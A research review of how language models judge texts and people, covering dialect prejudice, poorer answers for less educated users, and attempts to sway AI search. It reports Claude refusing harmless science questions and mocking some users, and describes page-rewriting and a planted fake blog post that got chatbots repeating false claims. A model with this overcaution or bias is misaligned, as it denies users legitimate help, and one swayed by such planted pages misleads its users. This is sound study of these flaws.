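The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. Every model associated the dialect with more negative traits than people chose in any of these studies. The results were very different when the researchers asked about African Americans directly. In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), GPT-4's top five adjectives for African Americans were "passionate", "intelligent",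 "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its top five for speakers of the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The team also asked the models to match speakers with jobs. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

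These percentages combine results from matched pairs with results from unrelated tweets in each dialect, which differ in topic as well as grammar. The researchers report that both sets of results went in the same direction.

To check whether models are biased against any departure from standard English, Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" ("about to"), were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

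Preference training did not remove the prejudice triggered by dialect. The researchers compared GPT-3 with its preference-trained successor, GPT-3.5, and rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5's adjectives averaged about 1.0, significantly better than GPT-3's. When dialect was the only hint of race, the average moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper also says that models with preference training have stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison found no significant change.

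Later studies confirm the bias against the dialect, but their results differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues when the prompt is explicit. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same paired tweets to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the African American versions less favourably overall, and the gap grew when both versions appeared together. This matters for tasks like ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

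Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further, whereas GPT-4 had been positive when asked about African Americans by name. The two prompts are not equivalent, since one names a dialect and the other a group of people. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) asked about race directly and found that every model it tested described African Americans unfavourably. Developers may therefore have removed less of the explicit prejudice than the GPT-4 results suggested.

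Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, this narrowed the gap on several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

Training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during preference training, often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

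### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each unchanged question, whereas the earlier experiments changed the wording of the text that a model had to judge. One biography describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village with "not much school there" and writes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Others describe Harvard neuroscientists or Texans who fix old cars. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama-3-8B on 1,000 school science questions and 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

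With these biographies, all three models answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly for less educated users than with no biography. Alexei and the Texan are close to caricatures, though, which the researchers acknowledge may exaggerate the results. For a more careful test, they wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

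| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Opus | 96% | 94% | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 67% | 77% | 74% | 66% |

The biographies did not affect GPT-4. Llama-3-8B did worse with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so the cause was probably the extra text rather than bias against uneducated people. Only Claude Opus showed the pattern in the paper's title, losing a few points for the less educated American and more than 25 for the less educated Iranian.

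Some of Claude's lost points came from refusals, which counted as incorrect answers. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no biography. The rate was also between 3% and 4% for less educated Americans and for educated foreigners, so the increase came from the combination of less education and foreign origin. For example, Claude refused to tell a user described as a Russian villager what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, to avoid the topic of weapons. Without the biography, it answered "nuclear" and explained why.

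The researchers also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users. In some, Claude seems to have been answering as the villager. Asked how to beat inflation, it replied in broken English that people in its village did not worry about such complicated matters. It may have been continuing the biography instead of answering as an assistant. The prompt made this mistake more likely because it was little more than a character sketch followed by a question.

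In both the patient-message experiment and this one, a model wrote many of the altered texts, so they may reflect a model's idea of how such people write. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of housing decisions, raises the same concern about its own sentences in two Nigerian varieties of English, which a model wrote, although two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them.

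### Whether the cues carry useful information

One could argue that some of these changes are justified because the way people write is evidence about them. A patient who writes with difficulty may have trouble understanding medical information, and may leave out an important symptom or misread instructions for home care. A patient who hedges may be unsure what they saw. In either case, a careful doctor would ask more questions and be quicker to suggest a visit.

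The patient-message results partly fit this defence. Typing errors and hesitant wording mostly shifted advice about home care towards caution, as the defence predicts. But lower-case text shifted it almost entirely towards less caution, and it is hard to see why patients who don't use capital letters would be safer at home. Extra spaces can come from faulty software, in which case they are not evidence about the patient. Changes in advice after swapping the patient's gender are also hard to defend, since the researchers had removed the conditions where gender should matter.

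Two gaps in the evidence make it hard to reach a firmer verdict. The clinicians based their recommendations on the original messages and might have advised something else after reading a hesitant or frantic version. The researchers also invited the models in the prompt to say what further information they needed, but scored only the three decisions. A model would have received no credit for answering a confused message with good follow-up questions.

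Whether it is defensible to use dialect as evidence depends heavily on the decision. Occupations are unevenly distributed across groups in the United States, so a dialect may be weak evidence about a stranger's job. But it is not evidence that the stranger committed a crime, and it cannot justify a harsher sentence for the same murder. The experiments by Hofmann and colleagues gave the models no other evidence, so they show that the association exists, but not how much it would affect a decision if the model also had a full CV or a day of testimony.

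The defence fails completely for the science questions, because a user's schooling might justify a simpler explanation but does not change which answer is correct. Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge does not explain those errors.

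## Conflicting web pages: relevance against quality of argument

A chatbot that searches the web often finds pages that disagree. For example, one page on whether aspartame causes cancer reports a 13% higher risk of cancer among people who consume a lot of artificial sweetener, while another quotes an industry group that dismisses the research behind such warnings. The chatbot has to write an answer from these pages, which may differ both in the quality of their arguments and in how directly they address the user's question.

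### How retrieval chooses what a model reads

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, describe AI search systems in which a conventional search engine does the retrieval and the language model adds citations to its answer. Web pages are often long, so many systems pass on only the best-matching passage from each. The software converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is to multiply them position by position and add up the results:

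score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ,

where q is the question's list and d is the passage's. With a question at (1, 2), a passage at (3, 1) scores 3 + 2 = 5 and a passage at (1, 3) scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the software keeps the second. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The score indicates whether a passage is about the question. It says very little about whether the passage is true or well argued.

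A page has to get through every stage to affect an answer. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a single-author survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that an answer cites a page as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved).

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 40% of questions, finds a certain page in half of those searches, and cites the page 60% of the times it finds it. It then cites the page in 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of answers. In one study that Martinez cites, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. Most experiments put the pages directly into the model's context, so they measure only how often the model cites a page it already has.

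### Pairs of pages that disagree

The best-known study of how models choose between conflicting pages is by Wan and colleagues, whose "Thanks for reading!" edit was described earlier. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions on topics from pharmacology to public transport. They turned each question into statements for and against, searched Google for both, and took the top 20 results of each search. From each page they kept the 512-token passage whose embedding best matched the question.

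Two models then labelled each passage as a "yes" or a "no", and the researchers discarded any passage if the labels differed. They also discarded any passage if the model under test gave a different answer when given only that passage. For LLaMA-2 Chat, an open model from 2023, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages with an average length of 365 words. The researchers call the dataset ConflictingQA.

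In each trial, a model read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had to answer with a single word. The win rate of a passage is the share of trials in which the model's answer agrees with it. For a "yes" passage p and a question with n opposing passages, each shown in both orders, it is

win rate(p) = (number of "yes" answers) / 2n.

In an invented example, a "yes" passage on aspartame is paired with each of six "no" passages in both orders, which makes 12 trials. The model answers "yes" in 6 of them, a win rate of 50%. Adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the passage raises this to 7 trials (58%), and making a different edit instead raises it to 10 (83%). The effect of that second edit is then 83 − 58 = 25 points, not the full 33, because a harmless sentence would have produced the other 8.

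Using both orders also controls for models that favour a passage because of where it appears. A model that always agrees with the first passage would give every passage a win rate of exactly 50%, so this bias could not make any passage look convincing.

### Which edits changed the answer

Wan and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 Chat, two other open models, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. They first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. They found no correlation between win rate and readability or variety of vocabulary. Similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. That exception may not mean much, because the GPT-4 analysis used only 38 passages.

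They then edited the "yes" passages in ten ways. Four edits made the passage more relevant to the question. The simplest added an opening sentence that said the text was about the question and repeated the question. Another added a sentence that stated the passage's answer outright. The other six changed the style or added material, such as scientific references, a more objective or confident tone, technical language, or contact details for an invented author.

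The relevance edits raised the win rate significantly. Most of the style edits did no better than adding "Thanks for reading!", and some did worse. So a scholarly look did little to sway these models, contrary to the complaint that models fall for style. Features that people use to judge credibility had little effect on the models' choices, but a sentence that only announced the topic did affect them.

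The effect of that sentence is hard to justify, because every passage had already passed a relevance test and the sentence gave no new reason to believe "yes". The effect of the added sentence that stated the answer is easier to justify, because it could help a reader who had found the passage unclear.

The results for style reflect less badly on the models than they seem to, because several of these edits gave a careful reader no reason to change their mind. An early Claude model wrote the scientific references without being given any sources to cite, so a model that could not look them up had little reason to give them weight. The edit that added information inserted six sentences that, according to the instructions, should not influence the answer to the question. Wan and colleagues conclude that models treat the informational content of a page as largely unimportant, but an edit that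 adds only irrelevant information can't show this.

The objective rewrites may also have weakened the argument. One original passage recommends landlines because they are "probably more secure than a cell phone", and tells readers to use them to verify strange requests. The rewritten version says only that landlines "may offer more secure communication", and drops the advice. If a passage like this lost more trials after the edit, the model might have been responding to the weaker argument.

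The comparison with people is indirect too. Wan and colleagues took the features that people care about from earlier research on credibility and did not show people the same pairs. People who saw those pairs might also have ignored a reference they could not check.

Some of the conflicts were only apparent. One passage on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics warns about erythritol, while the other recommends xylitol, a different sweetener. Two passages about the Florida panther disagree because one describes its decline and the other its recent recovery. Relevance is a sensible guide in such cases, since a passage about the exact substance or period in question is better evidence than one about something similar. But the software had removed web addresses and publication dates from the passages, so the models often could not tell which passage was more recent or who had published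 each one.

### What the prompt allowed the models to do

The researchers instructed the models to use only the information in the two passages, because they wanted to measure reactions to the evidence, not the models' existing opinions. This was reasonable, but it discouraged the models from comparing claims with what they had learned in training, which is the most useful check available to a model without a search tool. A model might have learned that a famous study found the opposite, but ignore that study because of the instruction.

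The models also had to answer in one word, though the paper notes that real answers can be more nuanced than a yes or a no. A good answer to many of these questions would explain why the pages disagree. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how readily models change their opinions, decided against using the dataset because the prompts may strongly bias the response.

Wan and colleagues also had each model rate single passages from 1 to 5, after showing it one example of each extreme from a study of human readers. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. They interpret this as an inability to express how convincing a passage is. The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. The models were asked "how credible is this source?" about a passage with no address or date, so they had little information about the source, and a passage can be credible without being decisive on a particular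 question. Under either explanation, a model's ratings are a poor guide to which pages will sway it.

Other studies support the finding on relevance. Du and colleagues found that statements that mentioned a question's subject influenced small models more than statements about something else, for 95% to 100% of open questions, depending on the model. Mentioning the subject is a much weaker test of relevance than closely matching the question. Their result for the word "Definitely" seems to conflict with the experiment on web pages, where rewriting text in a more confident tone brought no gain. Both results may be right, because adding one word to a short sentence is very different from rewriting a whole passage.

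In a larger test in 2026, Martinez, Vishwakarma and colleagues ran 252,000 trials on six models, each with two documents in the context, and varied eighteen factors. Relevance and position had the most influence on which document the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also had an effect, while formatting changes alone had little. The test partly confirms the earlier result but does not replicate it, because a model can cite a document first without accepting its conclusion.

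### Writing pages for AI search

Companies want chatbots to use their pages. In a 2023 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" for rewriting pages for this purpose. In their experiment, which Martinez describes in detail, they took 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways. They measured the share of the answer's words that the model attributed to that page, giving less credit to words that came later in the answer.

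An unedited page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and citing sources to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The popular claim that such rewriting increases visibility "by 40%" comes from the gain for quotations, which is about 41% in relative terms and about 8 percentage points in absolute terms. This gain applies only to pages that are already in the context.

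This need not contradict Wan and colleagues' finding that references gave no benefit and keywords gave some. The two experiments measured different things. A quotation or a statistic is easy to copy into an answer, so it can increase the space a page gets without making the model accept the page's conclusion.

Puerto and colleagues tested several of the same methods more widely, on about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents covering web questions, news, debates, shop products, video games and books. They measured how early the answer cited a document, so a rewrite that moved a document from third citation to first counted as a gain of 2. Martinez reports that only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, and none of these was in question answering. Moving a document higher in the context helped much more than rewriting it.

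They also varied how many of the competing documents used a method, and the average gain shrank as more of them did, partly because only one document can be cited first. An experiment that rewrites a single page will therefore overstate how much a method helps once everyone has adopted it.

Rewriting a page can even make it harder to find. In SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system that Martinez also covers, changing only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and about 6% less likely to be cited in the end. Raising the last factor of the product doesn't help if the earlier factors fall by more.

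Rewriting methods that learn from feedback seem to do better than fixed ones. *AgenticGEO* (2026) reports a score of 25.5 for its own learned method with a Qwen model, against 20.7 for keyword stuffing and 20.6 for an authoritative tone. In all of these tests, the researchers had selected the documents in advance.

### Rewritten product pages on the live web

For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published real web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of a product with the same specifications and almost the same price. A program filled in templates to write the original description and seven customer reviews, and five optimization methods produced the other versions. The researchers then asked language models for the best product in the category. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok opened the live pages, while other models received the same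 descriptions and reviews as plain text.

The table shows how often four of the six versions came first. If the text made no difference, each of the six would come first about 17% of the time.

| System | Original | CORE | E-GEO | Added statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 2.5% | 76.3% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 10.0% | 66.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok, Expert mode | 0.0% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
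| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, text only | 2.5% | 82.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 44.9% | 2.6% | 41.0% | 1.3% |

CORE works by trial and error. One model ranks the candidates, and the software revises the text it adds to the product until the product's ranking improves. The revised text produced large gains on most systems, including ones much newer than those in the earlier experiments. AgenticGEO did poorly here despite good results in its own paper. Its versions came first for only 3.8% of brands on ChatGPT.

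CORE had an unfair advantage on ChatGPT because Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings in the last rounds of revision. They did not count those rankings as results, but the text was still tuned to the system that later judged it. This can't explain CORE's success on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which were not used for tuning.

It is less clear that the systems preferred style to substance. The specifications stayed the same, but the methods could add claims to the descriptions and rewrite all seven reviews. A customer review is evidence about a product, at least to a reader who believes a customer wrote it. The systems were told to use only what was on the pages, so a shopper in the same position might also have chosen the product with better reviews. An automatic check of numbers in the descriptions against the specifications flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but it did not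 cover the reviews or any claim without a number.

The instructions for this method permit hypothetical data, and most of the added statistics were invented. The check flagged all 80 of these descriptions for claims the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". These versions still came first for 10% of brands on ChatGPT, four times as often as the honest original.

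Claude's results are almost the reverse of the others. It ranked the original first most often and put CORE last on average. Perhaps it recognised promotional text and marked it down. But each product's public name also included the name of the method or the word "Original", and a model might well prefer a product labelled "Original". When Kong and colleagues replaced these names with neutral ones on ChatGPT, CORE's share of first places was 76%, compared with 84% in a similar run with the real names. They report no such test for Claude.

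The order of the links also mattered. With equal prices, CORE came first on ChatGPT for 74% of brands when its link was listed last and 94% when it was listed first. On Gemini the figures were 24% and 29%, but CORE came first 82.5% of the time when the links were in random order. Position alone could explain that gap only if the middle positions were much better than both ends, which would be strange. Something else probably changed between the runs, so the Gemini figures are less certain than they appear from the single row in the table.

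None of this shows that models prefer machine-written text to human writing, because the original pages came from templates, not a human author. Martinez cites an audit in which a detector labelled as machine-written about 16% of 19,154 pages that AI search tools cited. That figure alone doesn't show a preference either, because if 16% of the pages available to the tools were machine-written, choosing at random would give the same result.

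### The hot-dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a post on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place, and listed invented people and real reporters who had agreed to be included below him. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that the post took 20 minutes to write and that Claude did not repeat the claim.

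The lack of competing pages explains much of this. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that public search interest in the topic was a flat line, which made it easy to dominate. The models had also learned nothing about the subject in training, as Futurism points out, so they had to search the web. The post's title was almost identical to the question, which is ideal for a system that searches by relevance. Germain repeated the trick with a post about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. When the host searched for the topic during the interview, Google's AI summary described an invented sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

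However, the lack of competing pages explains only why the systems found the post, not why they presented it as fact. Their answers could have included a note that the only source was the winner's own website. As Germain points out, a person who found the same page through an ordinary search would see whose site it was.

Nobody has published enough detail to show whether Claude judged the page better. By the product formula above, Claude may not have searched, may have searched without finding the post, or may have read the post and rejected it. Only the last would involve judging the text.

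Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later published a rival article that put her first, citing a more recent contest in Paris. Germain says the chatbot still named him as champion, though he could not remember whether it was Google's or OpenAI's. He suspects that his claim had more support in search results by then, from several blog posts and his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, the BBC article helped keep the chatbot repeating the claim even while debunking it, because the article was relevant and repeated the same words. This was a single attempt with no control, so Notopoulos's page may have failed for another reason, such as not being retrieved.

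Germain also mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind. He says, from memory, that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Many companies compete for such searches, so a shortage of other pages would not explain those citations. However, a citation does not mean that ChatGPT agreed with the ranking.

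## Source names and repetition: the same claim from a different publisher

The web pages in ConflictingQA were shown without web addresses, so the models had to choose between them without knowing who had published each one. In ordinary use, a model often sees the publisher's name, which can be useful evidence. Researchers have measured which names influence a model's answer and how strongly. They have also tested whether an irrelevant change, such as printing a claim twice, can undo that influence.

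### Invented facts from invented publishers

What a model learned in training about a real newspaper, including its politics and reputation, could affect the results of an experiment. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this in *Whose Facts Win?* by using invented facts and publishers. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, the descriptions of a small business owner called Sarah Kim differ only in her birth date, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. Each description is a plain table, so neither is better written. Without any sources, the models chose the altered detail between 49% and 54% of the time, so they showed little preference for either version.

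The researchers then put a source above each table. It was a government office (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper, a person with a common American name, or a social media user with a handle like @GrantedMortal7505. They asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail, and recorded the probability of each option. The source preference is the change in that probability when the sources appear:

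source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the date in the first table when neither table has a source, and 72% when the first table comes from a registry and the second from a social media user. The model then prefers the registry by 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the tables so that a tendency to pick the first table would not be counted as a source preference.

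Scoring by probability caused problems in the layout experiments. It is less of a concern here because all 13 models replied with a single letter when the researchers let them write an answer.

### Governments first, individuals last

Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models' combined ranking puts governments first, then newspapers, then individuals. This order stayed the same under three changes to the prompt, but naming an individual no longer had a consistent effect when the instructions left out all mention of sources.

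For Sarah Kim's date of birth, the ranking is sensible, since a registry keeps birth records and a stranger with a random username probably does not. Nobody can say whether the models moved by the right amount, because invented sources have no track record. The same ranking would be wrong for some subjects. A government may be a poor source on the size of a protest against it, and the paper notes that outside interests can capture institutions. A model would be wrong to apply one ranking to every subject, but tables of neutral facts can't show whether these models do.

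The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To check that the models were not just reacting to large numbers, the researchers replaced the word "circulation" with "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. Most other features tested had weak effects. For example, most models slightly favoured local newspapers, which might well know more about a local person. They also slightly favoured sources who were women or older, which is hard to justify for facts like these.

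When two tables conflict and neither has a source, the best answer is that nobody can tell which is right. The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", but most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2-7B gave it a probability of 0.2%, and Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59%. Naming the sources should make a model less likely to choose this option. The probability fell to 46% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it rose from 46% to 56% for Qwen2.5-14B and hardly changed for most models.

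### One claim, printed twice

The next experiment tested whether repetition could shift the preference for higher-ranked sources. A government table gave one value, and social media users, who had ranked lowest, gave another. The results table shows how much each arrangement shifted the source preference, compared with one user whose table appeared once.

| Social media side | Users | Copies of their table | Average shift |
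|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, separate tables | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| One user, table repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |
| Two users, one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |

When two users present separate tables, more people agree than with a single user, but the same text also appears twice, so this arrangement alone can't show which difference matters. When two users shared one table, which added a user without repeating any text, the models still chose the government's version. When one user's table was repeated, all 13 models switched to the user's version. Most of what looks like deference to a majority is therefore a response to repeated text.

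Suppose, as an invented example, that the registry is right 90% of the time (odds of 9:1) and each user is right 60% of the time (odds of 3:2). If one user disagrees with the registry, a careful reader would put the odds in the registry's favour at 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, or a probability of 86%. A second user who found the same date independently as the first lowers the odds to 4, or 80%. If the first user posts the same table again, the probability stays at 86%. A shift of 6 points for a second independent user is easy to defend, though the exact figure depends on the assumed reliability of the sources, but a shift of 30 points for a duplicate is wrong under any assumptions because a duplicate is not new evidence.

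A repeated table also beat a government table when the repeated one had no source. The effect of repetition was stronger when neither table had a source, so the source names weakened it slightly. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. The cause in language models may be simpler. Text that has already appeared twice in a document is likely to appear again, so training could teach a model to assign it a higher probability, but the paper does not test this.

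The result makes more plausible Thomas Germain's suspicion that his hot-dog title stayed in the chatbot's answers because several pages repeated it. However, the experiment repeated whole tables word for word, while web pages usually word the same claim differently.

### Reducing the effect of repetition

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction weakened the effect, but only Llama-3.1-70B returned to the ranking it had shown without repetition.

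They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to ignore duplicates. They used two copies of the model, a teacher that stayed fixed and a student that training could change. The teacher read each pair of tables once. The student read the same pair, and also a version with one of the tables repeated. Training adjusted the student to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition),

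where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero if they are identical. The part with the weight of 0.2 preserves the model's source preferences. The part with the weight of 0.8 pushes the student to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. The training examples used newspapers and named people, and the test used governments and social media users, so the student could not succeed by memorising particular kinds of source.

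| Test | Preference for the government, before and after | Shift from repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.55 points |
| Government against social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

The paper's headline figures come from the test against no source, where training cut repetition bias by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. Before training, repetition turned the government's lead of about 30 points into a deficit of 16, calculated by subtracting the shift from the preference. After training, the government kept a lead of 12 points in this test, but only about 2 points against a social media user.

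The "after" figures also include an added instruction to consider credibility, so the change is not due to training alone. The model's preference for the government over social media users nearly tripled. This may be an improvement, but it means the procedure changed the model's preferences as well as protecting them.

The paper acknowledges that software could have solved the problem in this experiment by deleting the duplicate table. On the web, removing duplicates would require working out which differently worded pages come from the same original source. Nobody has shown that the trained model could do this.

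### Real journals and newspapers

When the publishers are real, a model can use what it has learned about them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small, on journals, news outlets and online shops. For the journals, the researchers took recent papers and had ChatGPT paraphrase each title and abstract twice. A model saw both paraphrases, each with a different journal or conference attached, and chose one for a university reading list. Since both versions described the same research, a consistent preference had to come from the journal or conference name.

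The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. This difference is mostly defensible, because acceptance by a medical journal is evidence that medical experts have checked a paper, but it is little evidence of the quality of an algorithm for matching images. A model that simply favoured famous names would have chosen the journal for both subjects. The models were less discerning about papers on computational linguistics, for which they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a leading workshop on machine translation.

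The news experiment used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of the same event. The models had to choose the article with the best journalistic standards. Showing the outlets' names changed their choices substantially, and the effect was stronger in larger models. When Khan and colleagues swapped the names, the models still selected right-leaning stories that carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

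Some reliance on the source's name is reasonable here, since a fabricated quotation can look exactly like a real one. But the researchers also told the models to ignore preconceived notions about the sources and "focus solely on the quality of the article". This did little to reduce the skew towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, and sometimes increased it. Whether or not the original preference is justified, a model should set it aside when a user asks.

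Telling the model what to use worked better than telling it what to ignore. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it to choose by price. Choosing a seller is very different from choosing an article, but a newsroom might get better results by listing the qualities it wants in an article than by telling the model to ignore the outlet.

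A source's name can also lose its usual effect when it appears in another form. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its full name, but in only 53% when it appeared under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The models did better when a handle resembled the outlet's name. According to the paper, this could help impostors, who can easily pick a similar name.

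### Political leaning or reliability

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at which articles models cite in an answer. They collected 1,340 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning news passages from 2024, also from AllSides, and wrote a question for each pair that both passages could answer. Human raters found the two passages equally relevant in 94% of a sample of 50 pairs, so relevance, which mattered so much in ConflictingQA, can't explain much of the result. The researchers measured the balance of citations as

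(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations).

All five models cited left-leaning sources more often than right-leaning ones, with scores from 5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2%. A score of 10.6% corresponds to about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones, so the model cites the left about 24% more often. The paper understates this difference by describing the model as 10.6% more likely to cite left-leaning sources.

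Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names and swapped them between articles, and conclude that the political lean comes from the names, not the content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but did poorly from the text alone. Khan and colleagues instead describe the names as adding to an existing tendency to pass over right-leaning stories.

Neither result proves that the models choose outlets because of their politics, since AllSides rates an outlet's leaning, not its accuracy. If the outlets on one side had a better reputation for accuracy, a model that considered only reputation would produce the same imbalance. Preferring accurate outlets is defensible, unlike preferring a political side, but distinguishing the two would take independent accuracy ratings. The rankings don't seem to come from simple word association. In ten large training sets,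 Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings.

Citation counts from commercial chatbots are even harder to interpret. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that, from a list of ten outlets, ChatGPT and Claude cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most often and rarely cited Fox News or the New York Post. This pattern was less obvious in Gemini, but 99.4% of Gemini's citations were to sources outside the list, so there was little to measure.

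Availability also affects what a chatbot cites. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, points out that many prominent Western outlets charge for access and block AI companies' software from reading their sites, while state media are free. A chatbot could therefore cite state media often even if it would choose a newspaper when it could read both.

### Authors from different countries

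An author's nationality is much weaker evidence than a publisher's record, and it seems irrelevant when judging a statement of opinion. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as health care and the status of Taiwan. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with different authors, including "a person", "a person from China" and "a person from the USA".

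When no author was named, average agreement was generally above 90%. Naming a person from China as the author lowered it in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6 points. On international relations, its drop was 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant.

The models' explanations suggest that they marked a statement down when it didn't fit the views they expected from someone of the author's nationality. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal health care 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", on the grounds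 that the proposal did not match the American system. Hostility to China alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when their author was Chinese.

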